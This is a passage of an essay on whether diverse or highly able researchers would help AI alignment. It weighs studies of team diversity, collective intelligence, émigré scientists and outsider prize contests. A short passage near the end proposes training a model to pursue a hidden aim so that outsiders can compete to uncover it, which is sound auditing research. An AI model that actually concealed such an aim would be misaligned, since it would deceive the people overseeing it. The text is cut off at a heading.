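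It's hard to say how smooth the landscape of alignment is. One flaw can be enough to ruin a proposal, so an almost correct answer might be worth no more than a hopeless one. That suggests a rugged landscape, which favours diversity. But if the same people keep finding the fatal flaws, skill might still carry over from one proposal to the next, which would favour experts. A recruiter could test this by giving candidates ten flawed schemes to break, then another ten later. If the same people did well both times, the field should recruit more people like them. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that ability tends to matter more than diversity in hard technical and mathematical problems, a description that fits some alignment research better than the rest.

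The models also leave out the difficulty people can have understanding each other. Hong and Page admit this, and distinguish people who describe a problem differently from people who describe it the same way but search for solutions differently. People of the second kind can communicate easily, so Hong and Page suggest that a firm may want people who describe problems similarly but use varied search methods. For alignment, that would mean recruiting outsiders who can learn the field's concepts while keeping their own methods, though this wouldn't help if those concepts are wrong.

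### When nobody can tell which answer is better

In Hong and Page's model, every agent can see the true value of any position it looks at, so it always recognises a better answer even if it doesn't know where the best one is. Most of the models of whole communities assume something weaker, that scientists get at least some evidence about how well a method works. The alignment pessimists deny that researchers can reliably get such evidence for the problem that matters.

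The six-position ring shows how a shared mistake can hurt a varied group. Suppose position 3 is still worth 50, but everyone thinks it's worth 70. The two-step and three-step agents now finish there from every starting point. Even if they start on the best answer, the three-step agent leaves it for the overrated one. Their average falls from 60 to 50, while the one-step agent still averages 53.3 because it can't get from position 6 to position 3. The varied pair does worse because it searches better, so it always finds the overrated answer.

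The result depends on which agent is mistaken. If only the two-step agent overrates position 3, the pair still reaches the best answer every time, because the three-step agent sees the mistake and can move on. If only the three-step agent overrates it, the pair always ends there, because the two-step agent knows that position 3 is worth only 50 but has nothing better to suggest.

Michelini and Osorio modelled communities whose members judge approaches by different standards. If all the standards are legitimate, varied communities can do better than uniform ones, as long as everyone hears about every approach that anyone explores. An idea that one scientist has no use for may be what another needs. But if only one standard is correct, varied communities never do better, and they get worse as their standards diverge.

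Alignment researchers can reasonably value different things, such as whether a method works on today's systems or would help with much stronger ones. But whether a particular superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on their standards, so the second result is closer to the first critical try. In that model, though, each scientist adopts the approach they like best, and the scientists never combine their judgments, even though combining them is the obvious way to use people who make different mistakes.

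Another invented example separates variety in proposing ideas from variety in judging them. An able, uniform group has five distinct proposals, each with a 4% chance of working, while a varied, less able group has twenty, each with a 2% chance. Each group tries one randomly chosen proposal that it endorses, or does nothing if it endorses none. As in the earlier example about enhanced researchers, an ordinary judge endorses 90% of the proposals that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't.

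| How the group judges proposals | Chance of success with 5 better proposals | Chance of success with 20 weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 18.5% | 33.2% |
| By majority vote of nine ordinary judges who err independently | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| With one ordinary judge | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| By picking at random | 4% | 2% |

The varied group wins easily if judgment is perfect, but loses with one ordinary judge. The two groups do about equally well if a single judge wrongly endorses a little over 10% of the bad proposals. Consistent with this, *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems where it's hard to show that an answer is right.

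Nine independent judges raise the able group's chance of success by more than half, even though the group has no new ideas. They help because different judges wrongly endorse different proposals, so a majority endorses only about 10% of the bad ones. If all nine make the same mistakes, they do no better than one ordinary judge. So a field that can't test its proposals may gain more from critics who make different mistakes than from people with more proposals.

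Extra proposals also raise the risk of going ahead with a bad one, which on the first critical try is worse than having no proposal. With nine independent judges, the group with five proposals has a 36% chance of going ahead with one that fails. The group with twenty has a 76% chance, though the two groups are almost equally likely to succeed.

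## Do diverse teams do better research?

The models show how variety could help a group, but not how often it helps real groups. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports in several languages. It was a registered report, meaning the researchers committed to their main hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. More diverse teams did slightly better on average, but the difference was almost too small to matter.

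Wallrich and colleagues sorted diversity into three kinds. In their data, demographic diversity mostly meant differences in sex and age, cognitive diversity mostly meant differences in education level or degree subject, and job-related diversity meant differences in how long people had worked there or in their role. The last column below expresses each correlation as a bet, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

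| Kind of diversity or team | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse of two teams does better |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.024 | 50.8% |
| Demographic | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All kinds, research and development teams | 0.058 | 51.8% |
| All kinds, creative and innovative results | 0.056 | 51.8% |

A correlation of 0.024 explains about 0.06% of the variation in how well teams do. Ability predicts more of it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that three earlier meta-analyses found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. On the same assumptions, the team with the higher average IQ would win about 59% of the time, a modest advantage but about twelve times the one implied by a correlation of 0.024.

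Diversity helped research teams and teams doing creative work more than it helped other teams, which fits the theory a little better. Cognitive and job-related diversity also helped more on complex tasks. But all these average correlations were below 0.1, and the advantage for research teams came from job-related diversity, not the kind labelled cognitive. Wallrich and colleagues also used a crude measure of complexity, based on how much education or expertise a task requires, so professional sport counted as highly complex.

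### What the average leaves out

The results varied a lot around that average. The correlation would be above 0.215 in about one case in ten, and below −0.167 in about one in ten. Variety could therefore help some teams considerably and hurt others, even with an average near zero. If variety had a correlation of 0.3 with performance in a tenth of teams and made no difference in the rest, the average would be 0.03, close to what Wallrich and colleagues found. The average doesn't rule out that alignment is in that tenth, but anyone who believes it is needs a reason.

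Alignment researchers are also unlike most of the people in these data. Nearly half of the studies were about management teams, mostly senior executives. The usual measures treat all categories as equally far apart, so a physicist differs as much from a mathematician as from a sociologist. Hardly any of the studies measured whether one member would try an approach that the others never would, which is what matters for a shared blind spot. The few results on differences in personality and intelligence were inconclusive.

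Most of the data are correlations, which could mislead in either direction. For example, a successful company can afford to recruit more widely, which would make diversity look like a cause of success when it is a result. Negative results about demographic diversity also seem to be missing from the published literature. Wallrich and colleagues found only about a third as many significant negative results as they expected, so the true figure for demographic diversity may be lower than 0.014.

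The results also depended on how studies measured performance. With objective measures, the three kinds of diversity had nearly the same correlation with performance, between 0.020 and 0.025. When somebody rated the team's performance instead, the correlation was higher for job-related diversity and lower for demographic diversity. Wallrich and colleagues suspect that beliefs about diversity influence the ratings more than they influence the work. Alignment has few objective measures of performance, so mentors' ratings of a diverse team may mainly reflect their beliefs about diversity.

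### Do intelligent people make an intelligent group?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) proposed that groups have a general ability that depends surprisingly little on how intelligent their members are. The idea of general intelligence is based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for the same pattern in groups, Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups and gave them tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip.

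Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *collective intelligence*, accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores. It also predicted how well groups did on a harder task afterwards. In the first study, that task was checkers against a computer, and the correlation was 0.52.

A group's collective intelligence correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26). Among groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Groups with more women did better, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions. If these findings are right, a laboratory might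 gain very little from hiring an exceptionally intelligent researcher who talks over everyone else.

The weak link between average intelligence and collective intelligence is uncertain because the first study had only 40 groups. It found a correlation of 0.19, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. That range includes both zero and the 0.28 from the earlier research on IQ and group performance.

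Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, got nearly the opposite result. In three experiments with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Groups with more equal turn-taking or more women did no better. The two research teams used different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks resembled IQ test items, such as filling in missing letters, so it isn't surprising that groups of people with high IQs did well on them. Woolley and colleagues included tasks such as typing out a difficult text as a group, where coordination matters more.

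The results also seem to depend on who ran the study. Rowe and colleagues reviewed the attempts to reproduce the collective intelligence finding, and found that every attempt involving Woolley's collaborators had succeeded, while every independent one had failed at least in part. The correlation between members' average IQ and collective intelligence was about 0.10 in the studies by Woolley's collaborators and 0.32 in the independent ones. There were only a handful of studies in each group, so these differences might be due to chance, or to the choice of tasks.

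The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), supports Woolley. It combined 22 studies, with 1,356 groups in total, and found strong evidence for a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted this factor best, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, described the group's way of working as about twice as important as skill. But Woolley was one of the researchers, so the analysis isn't an independent check on her work. It's also hard to tell whether working well together improves performance, because people may cooperate better when things are going well.

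Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found that the same 22 studies fit a model with three components (memory, attention and reasoning) below the general factor. *High-performing teams*, an independent study, found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and any of Woolley's three predictors, but it did find that conscientious groups did better.

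Members' intelligence seems to matter more than Woolley and colleagues first suggested, at least for problems with a right answer, though a group may still waste much of it. The restriction to such problems seriously limits how well these findings apply to alignment. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which the general factor of collective intelligence appeared only for tasks with a clear route to one correct answer. The conceptual parts of alignment have no clear route and no agreed answer, and nobody has shown that groups have a general ability at that kind of work.

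Blanchard and colleagues also review research on confidence, which is relevant to whether groups would correct an overconfident genius. Confident people tend to dominate discussions and influence group decisions more. Two people do better together than alone when each accurately reports how sure they are, but overconfident pairs make more additional mistakes than well-calibrated ones. So putting two brilliant, overconfident researchers together may make their judgment worse. A quiet colleague who knows how uncertain they are could help more than a third brilliant one, if the others listen.

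Very little of this research measures differences in how people think. One exception is a 2019 experiment by Ishani Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues, who tested 98 groups and asked members whether they tended to think in words, pictures or spatial diagrams. Collective intelligence was highest in groups with a moderate mix of these styles, and lower in groups with very little or a great deal of variety. This makes sense if people need some common ground to use one another's ideas. But somebody else should repeat the experiment before anyone recruits on the basis of it, because Woolley's other predictors have done badly in independent tests.

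### Groups of autistic and non-autistic people

A team that includes both autistic and non-autistic people might be more cognitively diverse than one whose members merely have different academic degrees. It might also have more trouble communicating. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this with a version of the game of telephone, in which a story was retold from person to person along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved the story as well as chains of non-autistic people did, but chains that alternated between the two lost details faster.

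This result became popular because it suggests that the difficulty lies in the mismatch between people and not in autism. But the 72 participants formed only nine chains of eight, three of each kind. The original regression treated the participants as 72 separate data points, although nobody could pass on a detail that the previous person had left out. One forgetful person early in a mixed chain would have lowered the scores of everybody after them.

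Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. This time, chains of six people passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, and the analysis accounted for people being grouped in chains. Mixed chains did no worse than the others. For the fictional story, the data were about eight times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and for the factual passage 125 times as likely.

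The one unexpected difference was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but the evidence for this was weak and it didn't happen with the factual passage. People in non-autistic chains generally reported the best rapport. Telling participants whether their partners were autistic seemed to improve rapport a little, though the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant for the people telling the story.

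Crompton and colleagues suggest that the first result may have disappeared because the new participants varied more in age, sex and ethnicity, and that these differences might have hidden the effect of autism. That's possible, but a simpler explanation is that the first result, which came from nine chains, was a false positive. Either way, autistic and non-autistic colleagues can evidently pass information to each other about as well as anyone else can, which is good news for a research team. But a story-retelling task doesn't test whether they would have better ideas together.

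*Innovation through neurodiversity* (Axbey, Beckmann and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure that. Participants in the original nine chains had built towers from dried spaghetti and plasticine after watching the previous person build one. Axbey and colleagues showed photographs of the towers to 351 people, who had to match each tower with the one from the same chain. The raters matched 58% correctly for non-autistic chains, 56% for autistic chains and 54% for mixed chains, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The towers in mixed chains were therefore slightly less alike, and Axbey and colleagues conclude that mixed pairs were more innovative.

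This goes well beyond the evidence. The builders' task was to make the tower as tall as possible, and the mixed chains' towers averaged 53 cm, compared with 61 cm in the non-autistic chains and 59 cm in the autistic ones. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but they are no evidence that copying less led to better towers. Having hundreds of raters doesn't make up for the small number of chains, because they were all looking at the same 71 towers.

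*Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* describes groups whose members built towers together instead of one after another. Everyone in the all-autistic groups took part. In the other groups, some people did nothing, built their own tower or started again halfway through, and this happened most often in the mixed groups. The researchers didn't measure how good the towers were, so we can't tell whether people started again because they were confused or because somebody had a better idea.

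### What published papers can tell us

Laboratory tasks take minutes or hours rather than the years that research takes. Several large studies avoid this problem by examining what scientists have published. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues analysed which journals were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers. For example, papers often cite two physics journals together but rarely cite a physics journal alongside a child psychology journal. Uzzi's team identified unusual pairs by comparing the real reference lists with randomly shuffled ones.

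Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs of sources plus a few very unusual ones were the most successful. About 9% of them were among the most cited 5% in their field, nearly twice the normal rate. Papers with only the conventional base or only the unusual pairs were close to average. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to combine unusual pairs with a conventional base.

This fits Hong and Page's suggestion that a firm should want people who describe a problem in the same way but search for solutions differently. It also suggests that a newcomer to alignment who ignores the standard reading will probably do worse than one who reads it and adds something from immunology. But Uzzi and colleagues measured what people cited, not who they were, and a team's citations may not reflect its members' fields. Six economists can cite an immunology journal, for example.

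In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether later work replaced or built on earlier work. If people who cite a paper no longer cite its sources, the paper has probably replaced those sources. A paper's disruption score is the number of later papers that cite only it, minus the number that cite both it and its sources, divided by the total number that cite it, its sources or both. If eight later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and ten cite only its sources, the score is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A score of 1 means the paper has completely replaced its sources, and a score of −1 means every later paper cites both.

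Small teams were more disruptive, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. As teams grew from one person to fifty, their papers' disruption ranking fell by about 70 percentiles. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this. Most of the effect appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it is unlikely that small teams simply attract more original scientists. The same scientist may still bring odd ideas to small teams and safe ones to large teams. Longer reference lists also tend to lower a paper's disruption score, because they give later papers more sources to cite.

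These results are awkward for a field that wants variety, because the easiest way to get many kinds of expertise into one team is to make it bigger, and bigger teams produce less disruptive work.

In a 2020 study, Bas Hofstra and colleagues analysed the theses of about 1.2 million people who received American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted a thesis as novel if it linked two scientific concepts that no earlier thesis had linked, and measured influence by how often later theses used the same link. Students whose sex or race was underrepresented in their discipline introduced more new links, but other people used those links less often. Even when their ideas were equally influential, these students were less likely to have successful academic careers.

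We can't tell from this whether people overlooked good ideas or sensibly ignored weak ones, since a link between two concepts may be new because it is useless. The difference in careers is harder to explain by weak ideas, because Hofstra and colleagues compared people whose ideas had been taken up equally. Axbey and colleagues suggest that autistic people's contributions might be overlooked too, but Hofstra and colleagues had no data on autism.

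If colleagues do ignore good ideas from unusual people, recruiting such people won't be enough. In the earlier blind-spot example, an unusual recruit raised a group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If colleagues take up only two in five of the recruit's good ideas, the gain falls to 2 points. Other people ignored Dai's ideas for years before rediscovering them, so Dai would probably not find that figure too pessimistic.

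### Citations, truth and choosing one's colleagues

Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful or worth mentioning, not that it was right. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose main results other researchers had tried to repeat. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, perhaps because surprising results are more interesting and more often wrong. The problem is worse for alignment, because if researchers share a blind spot, a paper that exposes it may look irrelevant to all of them and get hardly any citations.

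Scientists also choose whom they work with, which can make mixed teams look better than they are. Suppose that mixing disciplines has no effect, but that one scientist in five is outstanding and writes a highly cited paper 15% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time. Outstanding scientists attract collaborators from other fields, so they work in mixed teams 60% of the time and the others only 30%. Mixed teams will then produce highly cited papers 8.3% of the time and single-field teams 6.3%. Someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that mixing disciplines raises the success rate by a third.

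Wu, Wang and Evans removed much of this problem by following the same scientists from team to team. Assigning people to teams at random removes more of it, but researchers can rarely do that for a project that lasts years. As a result, the experiments, which have good comparisons, tend to use trivial tasks, and the studies of real scientific publications have poor comparisons.

Almost all of this research also compares differences *within* teams, while the worry about alignment is that a whole field might share a blind spot. If a field had fifty small teams, each made up of people who think like each other but differently from every other team, Wallrich and colleagues' measures would give each team a diversity of zero. Yet the field would be extremely varied, and its teams would avoid both the communication problems of mixed groups and the caution of large ones. A field could also have mixed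 teams but little variety in its thinking, if each team contained a physicist, a philosopher and a programmer who all shared the field's usual assumptions.

An organiser could test this by randomly assigning people to mixed or uniform teams and giving every team the earlier exercise with flawed alignment schemes. The usual comparison would be the average number of flaws a team finds. Counting the flaws that every team missed would be more informative about shared blind spots. The organiser could compare that count for twenty mixed teams and twenty uniform teams, with a different background for each uniform team. The uniform teams could easily find fewer flaws on average and still have fewer flaws that every team missed.

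## What happens to a hard field when outsiders or a wave of talent arrive?

Deaths and collapsing governments sometimes change who works in a field for reasons that have little to do with how promising the field is. Economists call such events natural experiments, and they are useful here because nobody can randomly assign scientists to a field for twenty years. Three of them address more directly than any laboratory study what would happen if able or different people joined alignment research.

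### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, to find other papers on the same topic. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 clusters as a small subfield. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by similar stars who were still alive. They excluded the stars' own papers from the counts so that a death couldn't lower output just by removing one author.

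The two sets of subfields had shown similar trends before the deaths. Afterwards, the stars' former co-authors published 20.7% less in the affected subfields than the comparison predicted, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, which could be chance. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's existing rivals.

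Those extra papers were mostly well-cited ones:

| Citations, compared with all papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, below the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, below the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on sources outside the subfield. They rarely overturned the subfield's established views.

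The stars had rarely kept people out deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more-cited half of the stars, compared with 4% for the rest. A star's collaborators could apparently deter outsiders too. In the subfields of the more-cited stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% if the star's collaborators didn't sit on grant panels, but showed no sign of a rise if they did. These last comparisons are only correlations, because the subfields probably differed in other ways.

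About half of the stars died after a long illness and could have prepared successors, but the main results also hold for sudden deaths. A more serious limitation is that the newcomers wrote these papers instead of papers in other subfields. They didn't publish more in total, so the study doesn't show that science as a whole gained anything. Someone who thinks alignment is the world's most urgent problem would accept fewer papers in other fields in exchange for more on alignment.

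Alignment had one rough parallel when MIRI gave up technical research in 2024. A year later, organisations devoted to agent foundations, MIRI's old speciality, still employed only about eight people, so outsiders had not obviously rushed in to fill the gap. But MIRI's leaders were still around and advising against such work, which would put off more newcomers than a famous researcher's presence alone would.

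### Soviet mathematicians in America

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines what happened when a field gained researchers rather than losing them to death. After the Soviet Union ended, a large group of excellent mathematicians suddenly became available to the rest of the world.

Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades. In 1936 the Soviet press attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading mathematician in Moscow, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. His colleagues then began to publish almost entirely in Russian and within the Soviet Union. The two communities came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s, Americans published about three times as many mathematical papers as the Soviets overall, but the ratio of Soviet to American papers was 1.4 in integral equations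 and only 0.06 in statistics.

More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 averaged 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for American mathematicians. They were unusually able and trained in a different tradition, so if either quality helps a field, their arrival should have shown it.

An outsider can help when everyone in a group shares a blind spot. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor was able to help because Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

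The average effects on American mathematicians look much worse. Borjas and Doran compared 29,392 of them by how closely their earlier work matched Soviet specialities. Those with the most overlap stood to learn the most from the newcomers but also had to compete with them. After 1992, an American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published about 0.13 fewer papers a year, relative to one whose fields were unrelated to it. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, or about a third of what the average American mathematician published. The number of highly cited papers by the quarter of Americans with the most overlap fell by roughly 15–20%. The few who coauthored papers with émigrés avoided this fall but didn't produce more highly cited papers than before.

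Young mathematicians suffered most. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time posts in departments that grant doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. Junior researchers with Soviet-like specialities became much more likely to stop publishing. Including the émigrés, the whole group produced about 7,831 papers a year. Borjas and Doran predicted 7,548 without the influx, but the difference could be due to chance.

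Borjas and Doran still found losses when they allowed each field to have its own trend, and among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the losses were larger where more émigrés settled. Both findings weigh against the objection that Soviet-style fields might have been going out of fashion anyway. The objection that paper counts miss what matters is harder to answer, because the solution to a problem that has stumped someone for 20 years counts as one paper, the same as a routine result. The study also compares Americans with one another, so it can't detect a benefit that all of them shared. American citations to *old* Soviet papers rose by 40% relative to their earlier trend, which suggests that useful ideas did spread.

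### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, most of them because they were Jewish, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines what American inventors did after these chemists arrived.

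The study covered 166 US patent categories in which German or Austrian academic chemists held patents. Sixty included at least one patent by an émigré. The other 106, where only other German-speaking chemists held patents, served as the comparison. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' categories relative to the others, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

The émigrés might have moved into areas that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the categories in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they had no reason to choose research for its prospects in America. This estimate was higher, at a 71% increase. One possible reason is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the more promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the prominent biochemist Carl Neuberg because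 he "looked" too Jewish.

Established American inventors who worked mainly in the émigrés' areas were no more likely to patent after 1933 than other established inventors, and by some estimates were slightly less likely. Nearly all the growth came from new people. The number of inventors entering the émigrés' categories rose by 35% relative to the comparison, and about three-quarters of the extra entrants had never held a patent in any of the 166 categories. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents in these categories before 1933 and 568 afterwards. Some of that increase is automatic, because most of them could only have met and patented with an émigré after 1933.

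The 31% figure may be too high. Allowing each category its own earlier trend makes the estimates smaller or less certain. Before 1933, American inventors also averaged only about 149 patents a year in each of the émigrés' categories, compared with 218 in each of the others, so the émigrés' categories may have been catching up. The later gap between the two groups was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after World War II had transformed American industry and probably affected some kinds of chemistry more than others.

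### Why did one group crowd people out?

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The people already in the field did not become more productive on average in either case. The chemists' fields grew because other people followed them in, but mathematics had little room for more people. American mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts and for space in the same journals. The number of patents has no similar limit, and a company that sees a profit in a new chemical can hire more chemists.

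The studies also measured different things over different periods. Borjas and Doran mainly followed people who were already mathematicians, for 17 years. Moser and colleagues also counted inventors who entered the field later, and followed them until 1970. Soviet mathematicians did help some newcomers. Their American doctoral students published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, although students of Americans with Soviet-like specialities did worse than before.

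Neither study can separate the effect of ability from that of cognitive diversity, because both groups of émigrés had plenty of each. Separating them would require a comparison group of mediocre Soviet mathematicians with the same unfamiliar training, but American universities had no reason to hire such people.

Unfamiliar knowledge may also have spread little between areas of mathematics. Only 5% of references in papers on the ten most American areas were to work in areas that the Soviets dominated. The Americans whose work overlapped least with the Soviets' knew least of what the Soviets knew, but they also had little use for it. Diaconis was lucky that Soviet scientists had worked on his problem. An outsider in alignment would likewise need to know something that bears on a problem someone in the field already has, or persuade people there that they are working on the wrong problem, which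 is harder.

### Sending the problem to outsiders

A field can also send its problems to outsiders without changing who works in it. In 2010 Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of InnoCentive, a website where companies offered prizes for solutions to scientific problems that their own laboratories had failed to solve. The study covered 166 problems, which had attracted more than 12,000 scientists. Outsiders solved about 30% of the problems.

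Jeppesen and Lakhani compared winners with entrants who lost. The further a problem was from someone's own field, the more likely that person was to win. Women also did better than men, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest this was because women were more often outside the scientific establishment. The judges didn't know who had sent in each solution, so they couldn't have favoured either group.

But people chose which problems to attempt. A polymer chemist might try any polymer problem that looks interesting, while a physicist will probably try one only after seeing how to solve it. Entrants from distant fields might therefore be more likely to have an answer already, even if their distance didn't help them find it. In an earlier analysis of the same contests, nearly three-quarters of winners said their entries were based at least partly on solutions they had already developed. Asking outsiders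 was still a good idea, but a company that hired random physicists to work on polymers would probably have been disappointed.

The companies' specialists had also tried the problems first. Suppose specialists can solve 900 of a company's 1,000 problems, and outsiders then solve 30 of the remaining 100. A study of only those 100 would make the outsiders look better, even though the specialists solved thirty times as many problems. Someone who thinks the alignment field is stuck could fairly reply that alignment is like one of the remaining 100.

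In 2023, Feng Shi and James Evans found a similar pattern in tens of millions of scientific papers and patents. They built a model to predict which topics and which cited journals would appear together, and called a paper surprising if its combination was unlikely according to the model. Surprising papers were much more likely than predictable ones to be among the most cited 10%. They came most often from scientists in one field publishing a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often from versatile individuals or mixed teams. This fits the possibility that variety between groups matters more than variety within them.

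Shi and Evans could only study published work. Editors probably reject most papers by outsiders who have misunderstood the problem, so the published ones are likely to be much better than a typical outsider's attempt. Their study shows where many surprising successes come from, but a funder can't use it to estimate how many outsiders would fail for each success.

### Can a field have too many papers?

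Newcomers' ideas can help a field only if someone has time to read them. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject published few papers with years when it published many. When a subject was larger, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to displace old ones. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000.

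Chu and Evans think this happens because readers with too many papers to choose from fall back on well-known ones, so a new idea rarely gets enough attention at once to catch on. That is plausible, but fields also get older as they grow. An old field may have already found its most important ideas. Its famous papers would then stay the most cited however few new papers people wrote. The study is observational, and comparing a field with its own past can't fully separate the effect of size from that of age.

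Alignment is much too small for this to be a serious problem yet. The main machine-learning conferences have accepted far fewer safety papers since 2019 than electrical engineers publish in a single year. But safety papers compete for reviewers and readers with the rest of machine learning, which is a very large field. An unusual paper on agent foundations could easily go unread there even if every alignment researcher would have liked it.

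### Would alignment make use of newcomers?

Alignment's room for newcomers is closer to that of 1930s chemistry than 1990s mathematics. At its recent rate of growth, technical alignment research adds about 130 posts a year. The Soviet émigrés equalled about 1.5% of active American mathematicians, and 1.5% of the roughly 600 technical alignment researchers would be nine people. Nine newcomers would hardly inconvenience anyone, and they would be enough to more than double the staff of the organisations devoted to agent foundations. But if 336 people came at once, as they did in American mathematics, they would equal more than half the current field. Beginners would then struggle to find posts or experienced advisers unless funders provided both.

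The chemists' example also suggests that funders who recruit a brilliant outsider should pay for several younger people to work with them, because most of the benefit in chemistry came from people who entered the field afterwards. But American invention in the émigrés' areas was furthest ahead some twenty to thirty years after the dismissals, and a similar delay would be too long if human-level AI arrives within a few years.

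Gatekeepers are harder to assess. Publishing is easier in alignment than in biomedicine because anyone can post an idea on a public forum, but getting a salary is harder than posting because the field relies on a few funders and on personal recommendations. The deaths of the biomedical stars suggest that famous people can discourage outsiders without meaning to. A mathematician who might have a good objection to Yudkowsky or Christiano may not raise it for fear of being embarrassed if it is wrong, as nearly happened with the graduate student who had the unpublished list of disagreements. Funders could reduce this problem by judging some proposals without names, as InnoCentive's companies did.

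Azoulay and colleagues point out, though, that keeping people out could help a field at its beginning, because researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's work. Alignment is young enough for that to apply. But if one of its shared assumptions is wrong, keeping people out would exclude those most likely to notice.

The greatest difference is whether anyone can recognise a correct solution. Diaconis could check a Soviet proof, and a chemist could see whether a reaction worked. InnoCentive's problems attracted about ten submissions each, and roughly 3% of all submissions won. If the companies had been unable to test the submissions and had picked one at random for each problem, they would have solved about 3% of their problems instead of 30%.

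Some alignment problems have this property. A developer could train a model to pursue a hidden aim and offer outsiders a prize for discovering it. The developer would know the right answer, so a neuroscientist or a fraud investigator with an odd method could win without first persuading anyone that the method made sense. This would be a much fairer test of outsiders than the field's earlier prize contests, in which the organisers had to judge most ideas by argument.

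But nobody can plant a hidden aim in a system that doesn't exist yet, so a winning method might still fail on a much stronger AI. Similarly, an outside mathematician could prove a theorem in agent foundations and others could check the proof, but they still wouldn't know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the AI that developers eventually build.

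## Could enhanced researchers arrive before AI systems do the research?

A laboratory can hire an outsider within months, but no enhanced researchers exist yet. The best-understood ways of producing them start with embryos, so a programme that began tomorrow would have its first adults in the late 2040s. AI systems already do some research, and they will probably do most of it by then unless AI progress slows a great deal or governments stop it.

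### Which methods exist?

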